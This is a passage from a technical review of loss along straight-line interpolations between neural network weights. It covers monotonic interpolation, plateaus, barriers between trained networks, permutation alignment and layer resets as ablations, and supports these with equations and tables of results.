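The loss also rose slightly for both ResNets, at α ≈ 0.6 for ResNet-20 and α ≈ 0.99 for ResNet-50. It never rose elsewhere, so the curves were still roughly monotonic. But for most of the line's length, a search along it would have found no downward slope to follow.

Frankle then put partly trained weights at α = 0 instead of the initial weights. For VGG-16 and ResNet-20, rises in loss along the line first appeared when he started from about iteration 16 of 62,560, and for ResNet-50 from about iteration 256 of 112,590. The rises disappeared for starting points after iteration 8,000 for VGG-16, 2,000 for ResNet-20 and 50,000 for ResNet-50. The MNIST network had no rises from any starting point.

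One interpretation is that early training takes wrong turns. Another, which Frankle also raises, is that the line from the initial weights is a weak test because an untrained network performs so badly. If the starting loss is already that of a random guess, a mixture of weights can be useless without the loss rising. After some training, the starting loss is lower, so an equally useless mixture shows up as a rise.

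### Learning rate, optimizer and batch normalization

Lucas and colleagues trained a much wider range of networks to find out what stops the loss from falling steadily. They found that a large learning rate (the size of the training steps), batch normalization, and optimizers such as Adam can do so. Adam adapts the step size for each weight, while plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one step size for all of them. Width, depth, activation function and regularization made little difference.

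The table gives the percentage of networks whose loss rose somewhere on the line, for classifiers of MNIST digits and of Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. It counts only networks that reached a training loss below 0.1. The last column combines the runs from all learning rates.

| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
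| SGD, batch norm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 83 | 100 | 40 of 180 |
| SGD, no batch norm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 84 |
| Adam, batch norm | 17 | 68 | 83 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – | 99 of 130 |
| Adam, no batch norm | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – | – | 4 of 60 |

The totals suggest that the three causes depend on one another. Without batch normalization, the loss rose about as rarely with Adam as with SGD. The same holds for the ResNets that Lucas and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes. With batch normalization, the loss rose on 40% of lines for Adam and 22% for SGD, but without it, on only 6% and 9%. Some cells contain very few networks, however. Only four networks without batch normalization trained successfully with SGD at each of the two highest learning rates, so the zeros there are weak evidence.

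Adam's effect was larger in other comparisons. Across all the CIFAR classifiers, which also included older convolutional designs, the smallest Δ averaged 0.016 for SGD and 0.626 for Adam, and networks trained with Adam failed 3.2 times as often. Networks trained to compress and reconstruct MNIST images also failed more often with Adam.

The initial weights also affect whether the loss rises along the line. In one set of ResNets with batch normalization, trained with SGD, 54% of the lines had a rise under the usual initialization. When Lucas and colleagues instead initialized the networks so that each block of layers passed its input on unchanged, none of the 26 lines had a rise. With Adam, the same change reduced the share of lines with a rise from 77% to 27%.

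Networks whose loss rose somewhere along the line were not hard to train, and they were not clearly less accurate afterwards. On MNIST, average test accuracy was 96.94% for networks with a rise and 97.14% for those without. For VGG networks on CIFAR-10, the averages were 75.83% and 76.99%. Lucas and colleagues saw no clear pattern in these small differences.

They also replaced the initial weights with unrelated random ones and kept the trained weights at α = 1. For an MNIST classifier and a ResNet-20, the curves from 15 unrelated starting points behaved like the original curve, including when the original had a rise. The curve's shape therefore reflects the trained weights and the general region where random initial weights lie, and depends little on where that particular training run began.

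### When a steady fall is guaranteed

For some networks, the loss provably falls all the way. If a network's outputs are linear in its weights, the outputs move in a straight line as α increases. A convex loss, such as cross-entropy or squared error, is then a convex function of α, so it can't rise before α = 1 if its lowest point is there. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) describes an especially simple case, a one-layer linear model trained with squared error on inputs that vary equally in every direction. Training with very small steps then moves the weights exactly along the interpolation line, and the loss curve is a parabola.

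Lucas and colleagues extend the argument to outputs that bend a little. Let z(α) be the vector of outputs for one example, let the loss be the squared distance ‖z(α) − z*‖² to a target z*, and suppose that the trained network reaches the target, so z(1) = z*. As α increases, z(α) traces a path through the space of outputs. Its direction at each point is the unit vector u(α) = z′(α)/‖z′(α)‖, and the Gauss length is the total amount by which this direction turns:

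Gauss length = ∫₀¹ ‖u′(α)‖ dα

A straight path has a Gauss length of zero. By the theorem, the loss falls steadily if the Gauss length is below π/2, a quarter turn.

The reason is geometric. The slope of the loss is

L′(α) = −2 z′(α)ᵀ(z* − z(α))

and the remaining displacement z* − z(α) is the sum of all the later movements, ∫ z′(s) ds from s = α to s = 1. Therefore

L′(α) = −2 ∫ z′(α)ᵀz′(s) ds, over the same range.

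If the path turns by less than a quarter turn in total, every later movement points within 90° of the current one. All the products in the integral are then positive, so the slope is negative. The loss can rise only if the path at some point heads away from the target, and the path must then turn by at least 90° to get back.

The converse of the theorem is false, because an output that spirals in towards the target can turn any number of times while getting steadily closer to it. The theorem also doesn't cover cross-entropy, which has no finite target because the loss keeps falling as the correct answer's score grows.

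The experiments also differ from the theorem because they average over examples. If every example's path turns by less than π/2, every example's loss falls and so does the average. Lucas and colleagues measured the average Gauss length across examples, but an average below π/2 doesn't guarantee that the loss falls, since the paths of a few examples may turn much further. Still, networks with larger average Gauss lengths tended to have larger rises in loss, even when those averages were well above π/2.

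The Gauss length can be proved small only for special networks. Lucas and colleagues prove this for two-layer linear networks under restrictive assumptions about the data and initial weights. They also prove that very wide networks have monotonic linear interpolation with high probability. The weights of such networks hardly move during training, so a parabola centred on the trained weights describes the loss along the whole line.

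### Distance travelled and test accuracy

The proof for wide networks suggests that the loss is more likely to rise on a long line than on a short one, and Lucas and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments. Large learning rates, batch normalization and Adam all moved the weights further from their initial values, and the loss was more likely to rise along the line when the weights had moved further. Average Gauss length grew roughly as a power of the distance (R² = 0.616 for the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks). Both distance and Gauss length became large when they switched from SGD to Adam partway through training, regardless of when they switched.

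Vlaar and Frankle tested the link by changing the distance directly. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at three fixed learning rates, with ten runs each, and divided the distance between initial and trained weights by the length of the initial weight vector. The average was 1.03 at a learning rate of 0.1, 0.88 at 0.01 and 0.22 at 0.001. Only the middle group failed to show a steady fall, and it had the highest test accuracy. (Their text calls its curve non-monotonic, while their summary table lists it as a plateau.)

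This result is compatible with the pattern in the earlier experiments, because a tendency across hundreds of networks allows exceptions and a distance of 0.88 is not much shorter than one of 1.03. Vlaar and Frankle also interpolated the running averages of batch normalization between their initial and trained values, whereas Lucas and colleagues recomputed them at each α. In a test on one block of layers, those averages largely determined the shape of the curve. Still, the exception shows that distance alone doesn't predict whether a given curve will rise.

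Vlaar and Frankle mainly asked whether the shape of the curve indicates how well the trained network will perform. Their weight-decay experiment is the clearest evidence that it doesn't. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. With little or none, the loss rose on the line in some runs and fell steadily in others. At a strength of 0.0001, it fell steadily in every run. At 0.0005, it stayed flat and then dropped suddenly near the trained weights, and this setting gave the best test accuracy, about 92%. Stronger weight decay kept the plateau but lowered the accuracy, so the same shape occurred with both good and poor accuracy.

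Other changes gave a similarly mixed picture:

| Change to training | Loss from initial to trained weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start from weights already trained on ImageNet | falls steadily | higher |
| Start from weights trained on random labels, no weight decay | rises more | lower |
| Start from the peak of an earlier rise, no weight decay | falls steadily | higher |
| Use fewer training examples | falls steadily | lower |

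Taken alone, the pre-training results in the top two rows would seem to confirm the intuition of Goodfellow and colleagues that an easy task gives a smooth curve. The choice of starting point also matters. For the network that began with ImageNet weights, the loss fell steadily on the line from those weights to the trained weights, but it plateaued on a line from new random weights to the same trained weights.

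For the experiment in the third row, Vlaar and Frankle trained ResNet-18 without weight decay, picked the runs where the loss rose along the line, and saved the mixed weights at the peak. Training from these weights began at a higher loss than training from random weights, but it went faster and reached 91.1% accuracy, compared with 90.0%. Starting a little before or after the peak worked almost as well, so the peak itself was not an obstacle to training.

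Whether the loss falls steadily can depend on the data as much as on the network. For a fully connected network with two hidden layers, the loss fell steadily on MNIST. On a dataset of two interleaved spirals, the same design and optimizer gave a loss that rose above its initial level. In a deeper network on the spirals, widening the hidden layers from 50 to 500 units removed the rise, which fits the theory for wide networks. Both the narrow and the wide network classified every test point correctly.

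### Why the loss stays flat

A long plateau can arise on an ordinary loss surface. *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) traces it to how a deep network multiplies its weights together. If a network has r layers and its initial weights are close to zero, then at a point α on the line, each layer's weights are roughly α times their trained values. The input passes through all r layers, so the part of the output that depends on the input is roughly α^r times its trained size. For r = 10 and α = 0.5, this part is about a thousandth of its trained size.

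Biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs, shrink much less. If only the last layer has them, they enter the output once and are multiplied by α, so at α = 0.5 they still have half their trained size. The output scores are then approximately

α^r s(x) + αb

where s(x) is the trained network's output without the biases and b is the vector of biases. For small α the biases outweigh the signal from the input. The network gives the same answer to every input, the class with the largest bias, and on a balanced dataset with k classes its error rate is 1 − 1/k, the same as for guessing.

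An example is correctly classified only after its signal overtakes the gap between the biases. If the correct class leads by s in the signal but is behind by d in the biases, this happens when α^r s > αd, or

α > (d/s)^(1/(r − 1))

With d = 0.1 and s = 10, the threshold is α = 0.10 in a three-layer network, 0.60 with ten layers and 0.74 with sixteen. Deeper networks therefore have a longer plateau even if the trained network's signal and biases stay the same size.

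The explanation depends on the classes having different biases, which is surprising when every class has equally many examples and the biases start at zero. Wang and colleagues show how the differences arise in a simplified model that learns one class at a time. Training lowers a class's bias when the network gives that class too much probability on average. After the network has learned class 1, it gives class 1 a probability near 1 on that class's own examples and still gives it about 1/k on all the others. Its average probability is then too high, so its bias falls while the other biases rise. The class learned last ends up with the largest bias. The biases followed this order in small tests with two or three MNIST digits, but the authors note that they sometimes didn't in other cases.

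Experiments show that the biases cause the plateau in the error rate but not the one in the loss. Wang and colleagues trained ten-layer networks on MNIST and VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, with and without biases. Removing the biases shortened or eliminated the error plateau but hardly changed the loss curves. The same happened when they kept the biases but scaled those of layer h by α^h, so that signal and bias shrank at the same rate. The loss stays flat because the signal is too weak to produce confident predictions, whatever the biases are. With cross-entropy and k classes, the loss stays near log k, its value when every class gets equal probability.

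Smaller initial weights and deeper networks lengthened both plateaus, as the theory predicts. But the proof requires very small initial weights, so the theory doesn't fully cover VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, which had a plateau with standard initial weights too.

Wang and colleagues also construct two functions to show that the shape of the curve and the difficulty of optimization can come apart completely. Minimizing one of them is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known or expected, but the loss from a simple starting point to the minimum is convex and falls all the way. The other is easy to minimize and has a rise on the line. With r for the distance from the origin, it is

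f(x, y) = (1 − y/3r)(r⁴ − 2r²)

and f = 0 at the origin. Its lowest value, −4/3, is at (0, −1). The straight line there from (0, 1) starts at −2/3 and climbs to 0 at the origin, but a circular valley connects the two points. Gradient descent that starts slightly to one side of (0, 1) can follow the valley around to the minimum.

### A steady fall can be far from a parabola

The plateau matters for Taylor estimates because a curve can fall steadily and still look nothing like a parabola. To see how large the error can be, extend the two-weight network to a chain of r weights, y = w₁w₂⋯w_r x, with a correct output of 1 for x = 1 and loss ½(1 − y)². Put all weights at 0 for α = 0 and at 1 for α = 1. The loss is

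L(α) = ½(1 − α^r)²

which never rises, so the smallest Δ is zero for every r. An experimenter who resets the trained network and estimates the damage from its derivatives uses the parabola ½r²(1 − α)².

| α | Loss, r = 2 | Loss, r = 10 | Parabola from the trained weights, r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (initial) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 0.439 | 0.500 | 28.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.281 | 0.499 | 12.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.096 | 0.445 | 3.13 |
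| 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.212 | 0.5 |
| 1 (trained) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true effect of the reset is 0.5 in both networks. The second-order estimate is 2 for two weights and 50 for ten, so it is too high by a factor of r², where r is the number of weights. With ten weights, the parabola's error stays below 10% of the full effect for only the first 5% of the way back from the trained weights, compared with 30% for two. With ten weights, the first nine derivatives at the initial weights are all zero, so an estimate based on them would wrongly show that training doesn't change the loss.

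Cross-entropy adds saturation, which pulls the estimate in the opposite direction. Suppose a model that chooses between two answers has a margin of 6α^r in favour of the correct one. For r = 1, this is the earlier saturated model, and the second-order estimate for resetting the weights is 0.059, while the true value is 0.69. For r = 10 the estimate is 3.9, far too high. For r = 4 it is 0.68, almost exactly right, but only because the two errors cancel. Halfway back to the initial weights, the loss is 0.52 but the parabola gives 0.19, so a steady fall in loss and an accurate endpoint are not evidence that the parabola holds along the line.

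A parabola with zero slope and positive curvature at the trained weights falls steadily from the initial weights to the trained weights. If the measured loss rises anywhere between them, it does not follow that parabola.

Even measuring the curvature would require care on lines like Frankle's. ResNet-50's loss had already reached its plateau one hundredth of the way from the trained weights back to the initial ones, so a finite difference with a step of 0.01 would span the whole drop.

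### Later tests and language models

Small networks continue to show the steady fall. The 2026 study *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* trains networks to solve physical equations, using two types of loss and three ways of choosing the initial weights. The loss fell monotonically along all 60 lines, but the networks had only two hidden layers of 20 units.

In an ordinary network, swapping two hidden units together with their weights doesn't change the output, so many different weight settings compute the same function. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) suggests that these symmetries may affect the shape of the loss curve. Networks built without them had curves that were more often monotonic and convex than those of ordinary networks, though some still rose in places.

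Direct evidence for language models is limited. Goodfellow and colleagues tested an LSTM. Lucas and colleagues trained two copies of RoBERTa, a transformer, on Esperanto text for one pass through the data, and the loss fell steadily from both initial settings to both trained ones. Vlaar and Frankle left transformers for future work, and noted that these models usually need optimizers like Adam.

More recent experiments use partly trained weights at α = 0. *Extra-Merge* (2026) interpolates between successive checkpoints, which are weights saved during a language model's training. The loss was U-shaped, much lower at the midpoint than at either end. This curve is convex but not monotonic, and its smallest Δ is the rise in loss from the bottom of the U to the later checkpoint. The paper attributes the shape to the weights bouncing between the steep sides of a valley, which puts their average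 nearer the floor. When each end was an average of several checkpoints, the loss fell steadily from the earlier average to the later one.

Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further for a particular purpose, often gives monotonic curves too. *Edit at your own risk* (2023) reports that as α moves the weights from their original values to their fine-tuned ones, accuracy rises steadily when measured on the new task and falls when measured on the original task.

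*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) measured cross-entropy along straight lines from instruction-tuned language models (α = 0) to their base models (α = 1). For two Qwen2.5 models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the loss fell steadily towards the base model, by 0.04 to 0.09 nats. For two other Qwen2.5 variants, which had gone through much more training, on code and on mathematics, the loss rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats.

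## Barriers between two trained networks

When both ends of an interpolation line are trained networks, researchers mostly want to know how far the loss rises between them. They call this rise a barrier. If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks have linear mode connectivity, and every mixture on the line works about as well as the networks at its ends.

### Two definitions of the barrier

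Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, compare the highest point on the line with the mean of the two ends. They use the error rate, but the same formula works for the loss:

height above the mean = max L(α) − ½[L(0) + L(1)]

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, instead compare each point with the chord, the straight line between the two endpoint losses:

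height above the chord = max {L(α) − [(1 − α)L(0) + αL(1)]}

The definitions agree when the two ends have the same loss, because the chord is then level. When the losses differ, Entezari and colleagues prefer the chord because it gives a barrier of zero if the loss changes at a constant rate from one end to the other.

An intact network and an ablated one nearly always have different losses, so the first definition can give a barrier even when the loss has no hump. Suppose the loss rises steadily from 3 nats at the intact network to 5 at the ablated one. The highest loss is 5 and the mean of the endpoint losses is 4, so the barrier is 1 nat. Whenever the loss stays between its endpoint values, this definition gives a barrier of exactly half the difference between them. For a harmful ablation, that is half the ablation effect, which can be calculated from the endpoint losses alone.

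The table applies both definitions to four of the earlier small examples, with the intact network at α = 0. The last column gives the maximum distance the curve falls below the chord.

| Ablation | Ablation effect | Height above mean | Height above chord | Depth below chord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only w₂ removed | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Both weights removed | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.065 | 0.037 |
| Saturated probability | 0.691 | 0.345 | 0 | 0.336 |
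| ReLU unit | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.281 |

Only the curve for removing both weights rises above its chord. Its loss never exceeds the loss at the ablated end, so an ablation line can have a barrier without a hump, simply because some of the damage comes early. Damage that comes late puts the curve below the chord. Neither definition of the barrier measures this, so the depth below the chord is worth reporting too.

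Measuring the barrier only at the midpoint, which works for pairs of trained networks, can also fail for ablations. Entezari and colleagues measured only at α = 0.5 after finding that this changed the result by less than 0.0001. When both weights are removed, the curve is furthest above its chord at α ≈ 0.73, and its height above the chord at the midpoint is less than half as much.

### Two copies of a partly trained network

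Frankle and colleagues wanted to know how much the random order of the training data affects where training ends. They called their method instability analysis:

1. Train a network for k steps.
2. Make two copies and finish training each with its own random data order and random alterations to the images.
3. Measure the error rate at 30 evenly spaced values of α between the finished copies.
4. Subtract the mean error of the two copies from the highest error on the line.

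They averaged the result over nine combinations of initial weights and data orders, and called a network stable if the average was below 2%.

When the copies separated at k = 0, before any training, only the small MNIST network was stable. Its error rose by less than one percentage point along the line between the copies. For every other network, the error rose to the level of random guessing. The barrier disappeared when the copies shared a short period of training first.

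| Network | Dataset | Test-error barrier gone from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | the start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | iteration 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | iteration 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

For the two ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, the barrier was slightly higher in training error than in test error. The training barrier disappeared at a later starting point than the test barrier for ResNet-50, and it was still there at the latest starting point tested for Inception-v3.

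Copies that separate later also have less time to move apart, which alone could explain the result. Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on ResNet-20 and VGG-16, training the copies for a full-length run after they separated, whatever the value of k. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment.

They also linked these barriers to pruning. In iterative magnitude pruning, one trains a network, deletes the smallest weights, returns the others to their values at step k and trains again. With k = 0, a ResNet-20 that kept 16.8% of its weights was 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the full network, and a VGG-16 that kept 1.5% was 2.8 points less accurate. A LeNet that kept 3.5% lost only 0.1 points. The very sparse networks reached full accuracy only if they were stable, meaning that two copies trained on the data in different orders had no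 barrier between them. For the larger networks, this required returning the weights to their values from early in training instead of their initial values.

In *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) looked for the simplest non-linear network that reliably has no barrier between copies with the same initial weights, then tested which changes to that network create a barrier. They evaluated 11 points per line and began with linear networks. Those trained on MNIST with SGD had almost no barrier, even with eight layers. With Adam, the eight-layer network had a barrier of about 74 percentage points at the lower of two learning rates. A linear network computes a linear function however many layers it has, but its layers multiply together, so averaging the weights of two such networks does not average their outputs.

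The chosen non-linear network had one hidden layer of ReLU units. At the higher learning rate for each optimizer, its barrier in test error was 0.05 points with SGD and 2.9 points with Adam. Raising Adam's learning rate gradually over the first 10 of 200 epochs cut the barrier with Adam to 0.2 points, further evidence that early training matters most. Convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at many positions in an image, had larger barriers than layers with the same connections but separate weights at each position.

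### The order of the neurons

Networks that start from different random weights usually have a large barrier between them. This can happen even if they have learned the same thing, because the order of the neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary.

Take a network with two hidden units,

y = a₁ReLU(w₁x) + a₂ReLU(w₂x)

and let the correct output be x. Network A has w₁ = a₁ = 1 and w₂ = a₂ = −1, so its first unit handles positive inputs and its second handles negative ones. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order. Both networks are perfect. On the line from A (α = 0) to B (α = 1), every weight is 1 − 2α times its value in A, so at the midpoint all four weights are zero and so is the output. For x = 1 or x = −1, half the squared error is

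L(α) = ½(1 − (1 − 2α)²)²

which is 0.28 at α = 0.25 and 0.5 at α = 0.5. The barrier is 0.5, between two networks that compute exactly the same function.

Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, gives the general argument. Let a layer compute φ(Wx), where φ acts on each neuron separately, and let the next layer multiply the result by V. A permutation matrix P reorders the neurons by changing W to PW. Changing V to VPᵀ undoes the effect:

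VPᵀφ(PWx) = VPᵀPφ(Wx) = Vφ(Wx)

The first step works because φ is the same for every neuron, and the second because PᵀP is the identity matrix. A layer of d neurons has d! possible orders, and the counts multiply across layers. Two hidden layers of ten neurons each have about 13 trillion equivalent orders.

Permutation alignment reorders the neurons of network B to match those of network A before interpolating. One method, weight matching, looks for the order that minimizes the distance between the two weight settings. Reordering doesn't change B's outputs or its loss, so alignment can only affect the loss between the endpoints. In the two-unit example, the aligned B is identical to A and the barrier disappears. Separately trained networks rarely learn exactly the same neurons, so some barrier may remain.

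Entezari and colleagues conjectured that, in wide enough networks, most solutions SGD finds would have no barrier between them once their neurons were suitably reordered. They could not search every order, so they tested the idea indirectly. They randomly reordered the neurons of one trained network to make many equivalent copies, then compared the barriers between these copies with those between networks trained from different initial weights. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the two sets of barriers behaved similarly. This is consistent with the conjecture but doesn't establish it, because a barrier-free order certainly exists for copies of a single network but may not exist for separately trained ones.

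Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) gave more direct evidence in *Git Re-Basin*. They developed three alignment algorithms and found a line with no barrier between two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, which they believed was the first such result. They also constructed a counterexample to the idea that all solutions share one basin once their units are reordered.

Alignment works best in very wide networks. According to *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025), earlier studies had to widen ResNet-20 by a factor of 32 and VGG-16 by a factor of 4 before weight matching removed the barrier. The same paper reports that widening the networks without any reordering steadily improves the averaged network until it matches the originals. Kiss and colleagues found that large barriers remained after alignment in ResNet-20 at normal and double width. Widening may not always lower the barrier,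 since *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* describes a barrier after alignment that follows a double-descent pattern as two-layer ReLU networks get wider.

The remaining barrier arises partly because averaging weakens the signals inside the network. Suppose two matched neurons have inputs with the same variance σ² and a correlation of r across the data. Their average has variance ½(1 + r)σ², so with r = 0.5 the variance falls by a quarter after one layer, and later layers can lose more. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) credits Jordan and colleagues with showing that this drop in variance can persist after alignment, and with a repair that rescales the signals.

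Connecting networks in pairs doesn't guarantee that larger groups can be connected. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) notes that the existing evidence allows a different reordering for each pair. If one reordering of each network connected it to all the others at once, one could average three or more networks without raising the loss. The paper does find that a single reordering can align two whole sequences of networks saved at successive stages of training or pruning.

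Models fine-tuned from the same base rarely need alignment. Crisostomi notes that they tend to be much better connected, partly because pre-training has already fixed what each neuron does.

### A barrier on the line and a curved way around it

Two trained networks can have a barrier on the straight line between them and still be joined by a curved path of low loss. In the two-weight network with loss ½(1 − w₁w₂)², every point on the curve w₂ = 1/w₁ has zero loss. The points (c, 1/c) and (1/c, c) lie on the same branch of this curve, so a path of zero loss joins them. At the midpoint of the straight line between them, both weights equal (c + 1/c)/2, and the loss is 0.16 for c = 2, 6.2 for c = 4 and 300 for c = 10.

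In *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) prove that two connected solutions in much larger networks can also have an arbitrarily high barrier on the line between them. This holds whenever one layer can grow while the next shrinks to compensate, as with ReLU units. The highest barriers require very large weights. They suggest that SGD may reach only a small part of the set of solutions, which would explain why low barriers are common in practice.

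Researchers have found curved low-loss paths between many separately trained image classifiers that have a barrier on the straight line between them. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) reports such paths for an image generator and for a model that matches images with text. A high barrier on the straight line is therefore weak evidence that two networks lie in separate basins.

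### Curvature inside a low-loss line

In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) repeated the copying experiment with ResNet-20. At points along each line, they measured the loss and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. The curvature was higher between the copies than at either end, even on lines with no barrier, where the loss stayed low.

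They then compared how much the loss and the curvature varied along the line by dividing each one's highest value by its lowest. The loss varied more than the curvature when the copies had separated early in training, but less when they had separated later, so the bump in curvature persisted at later separation times than the barrier in loss did. A ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 gave similar results.

The largest eigenvalue is not the directional curvature δᵀHδ, and a loss curve can't reveal it. Consider a loss with two weights,

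L(x, y) = ½(1 + 4y(1 − y))x²

On the line from (0, 0) to (0, 1), the loss and the directional curvature are zero everywhere. But the curvature at right angles to the line rises from 1 at each end to 2 at the midpoint, so the valley around the line is narrower in the middle.

Di Carlo and colleagues argue that narrow stretches of the path help to keep training near its ends, an effect they call entropic confinement. If the loss is ½g(y)x², where y is the position along the path, x is the sideways displacement from it and g(y) is the sideways curvature, then random training noise of strength T gives x a variance of T/g(y). When x is not zero, the loss has a slope along y of ½g′(y)x². This slope averages ½Tg′(y)/g(y), which pushes the weights towards places where g is smaller, unless the noise is zero.

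They tested for this confinement on curved low-loss paths between separately trained Wide ResNets. They started a network partway along such a path, trained it with SGD and regularly returned it to the nearest point on the path. The network drifted back towards an end, and it drifted faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates, both of which make training noisier. In one case it drifted to an end where the loss was slightly higher. They measured only the loss and the curvature on the straight lines, so the evidence for confinement there is less direct.

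### Small gains near the ends

The small accuracy gains that Kiss and colleagues found near the ends of their lines depend on width and alignment. They trained 100 ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at each of several widths and compared 50 pairs with and without alignment. The table gives the average change in test accuracy, in percentage points, at the distance from the ends they had fixed for each width.

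| Width | Distance from the end | Aligned pairs | Unaligned pairs | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 0.05 | +0.05 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| 8 times | 0.0075 | +0.12 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| 16 times | 0.1 | +0.18 | −0.07 | 0.00 |

At 16 times the normal width, the standard deviation of the individual gains was 0.14 points, so the average gain is small but clear. The moves in random directions were as long as the line to the aligned partner, so the distance moved doesn't explain the gain. Kiss and colleagues also reflected a random half of the partner's weights around those of the first network, which keeps each weight at the same distance from its counterpart. Accuracy then fell by 0.08 to 0.09 points.

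The loss also improved. In a separate test at 16 times the normal width, Kiss and colleagues chose the mixture on one part of the test data and measured it on the rest, where cross-entropy fell from 0.235 to 0.222. The effect was much larger in damaged networks. After they deleted 95% of the weights, average accuracy dropped from about 94.5% to 74.6%, and moving a little way towards the partner network then recovered about 1.6 percentage points.

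At 16 times the normal width, about 60 of the 10,000 test images changed from wrong to right near each end of the line, and about 40 changed from right to wrong. The cause of this net gain is not known. There is only weak evidence that the mixed network copies correct answers from its partner. Of the 60 new correct answers, 41 matched the partner's top choice, and 39 matched the top choice of an unrelated third network.

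### From trained pairs to ablations

Ablation leaves the remaining weights in place, so an intact network and its ablated version already have their neurons in the same order. They do not need to be aligned, and differences in neuron order cannot explain a hump in the loss along the line between them. The ablated network is also not the product of training, so there is no reason to expect a low loss or zero slope at α = 1. How often trained networks connect without a barrier is therefore weak evidence of how often ablation lines have barriers.

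The two-unit example does carry over in one respect: the losses at the endpoints do not determine the loss between them. Reordering B's units lowered the barrier from 0.5 to zero without changing the loss at either endpoint.

Even if the loss stays low along the whole line, a derivative at the intact weights can mislead. Take an artificial ablation whose loss curve is a small ripple,

L(α) = 0.005(1 − cos 10πα)

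The loss never rises by more than 0.01, and the ablation effect is zero. But the directional curvature oscillates between −4.9 and 4.9. It is 4.9 at α = 0, so the second-order estimate of the ablation effect is about 2.5.

The sideways curvature matters when an experimenter ablates more than one component. If y in the earlier formula is the strength of one component and x is a small change to another, the same x raises the loss twice as much when the first component is at half strength as when it is at zero or full strength. The first component's own loss curve is flat, so the experimenter can detect this only by changing the second component at several strengths of the first.

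## Moving one layer at a time

The lines from initial to trained weights, and those between trained networks, move every weight at once. An ablation usually changes one part of a network and leaves the rest alone. A layer-wise line does the same: it moves one layer from its trained value to a reset value and keeps all the other layers as trained. For layer ℓ, with the trained value at α = 0,

θ^(ℓ)(α) = (1 − α)θ^(ℓ)_trained + αθ^(ℓ)_reset

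The reset value can be zero, the layer's initial weights, or new random weights. The ablation effect for that layer is L(1) − L(0).

The choice of line makes a large difference in a deep network because the layers multiply together. Take the earlier chain of ten weights, all equal to 1, with loss ½(1 − y)². If one weight moves a fraction α of the way to zero, the loss is ½α², which is 0.005 at α = 0.1. If all ten move together, the loss at α = 0.1 is 0.21. The second-order Taylor estimate is exact for the single weight, but it is a hundred times too high when all ten weights reach zero.

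### Resetting a layer

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, measured the error at the two ends of this line. They trained image classifiers, then reset one layer at a time, either to its weights from before training or to new random weights from the same distribution, and tested the network without retraining it. They call a layer ambient if the reset barely changes the error and critical otherwise.

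In a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 256 units each, trained on MNIST, resetting the first layer to its initial weights severely damaged performance, while resetting any other layer had little effect. Giving any one layer new random weights instead reduced accuracy to chance, probably because the trained layers had adapted to the particular random weights around them. The effect of ablating a layer therefore depends on the values that replace its weights, even when those values contain nothing learned from the data.

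How far a layer moved during training did not indicate whether it was critical. The network's width mattered more, and the layers above the first became more robust as the network got wider. This trend was weaker on the harder CIFAR-10 images.

In VGG networks the critical layers were again near the input, but there were more of them. In ResNets they were spread through the network. A ResNet is divided into stages, each made of several blocks. Most blocks add their output to an unchanged copy of their input. This copy still gets through when the block's weights are random, which may be why giving the ambient blocks new random weights also did little harm. The first block of a stage changes the size of the signal, so it can't pass on an unchanged copy.

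With those first blocks excluded, resetting one block to its initial weights raised the error on CIFAR-10 from 8.4% to an average of 9.8% for ResNet-50, and from 8.5% to 8.7% for ResNet-152. On ImageNet, the error rose from 34.7% to an average of 38.5% for ResNet-50, and from 31.7% to 32.4% for ResNet-152. The standard deviation for ResNet-50 on ImageNet was 5.4 points, so resetting some blocks raised the error far more than average.

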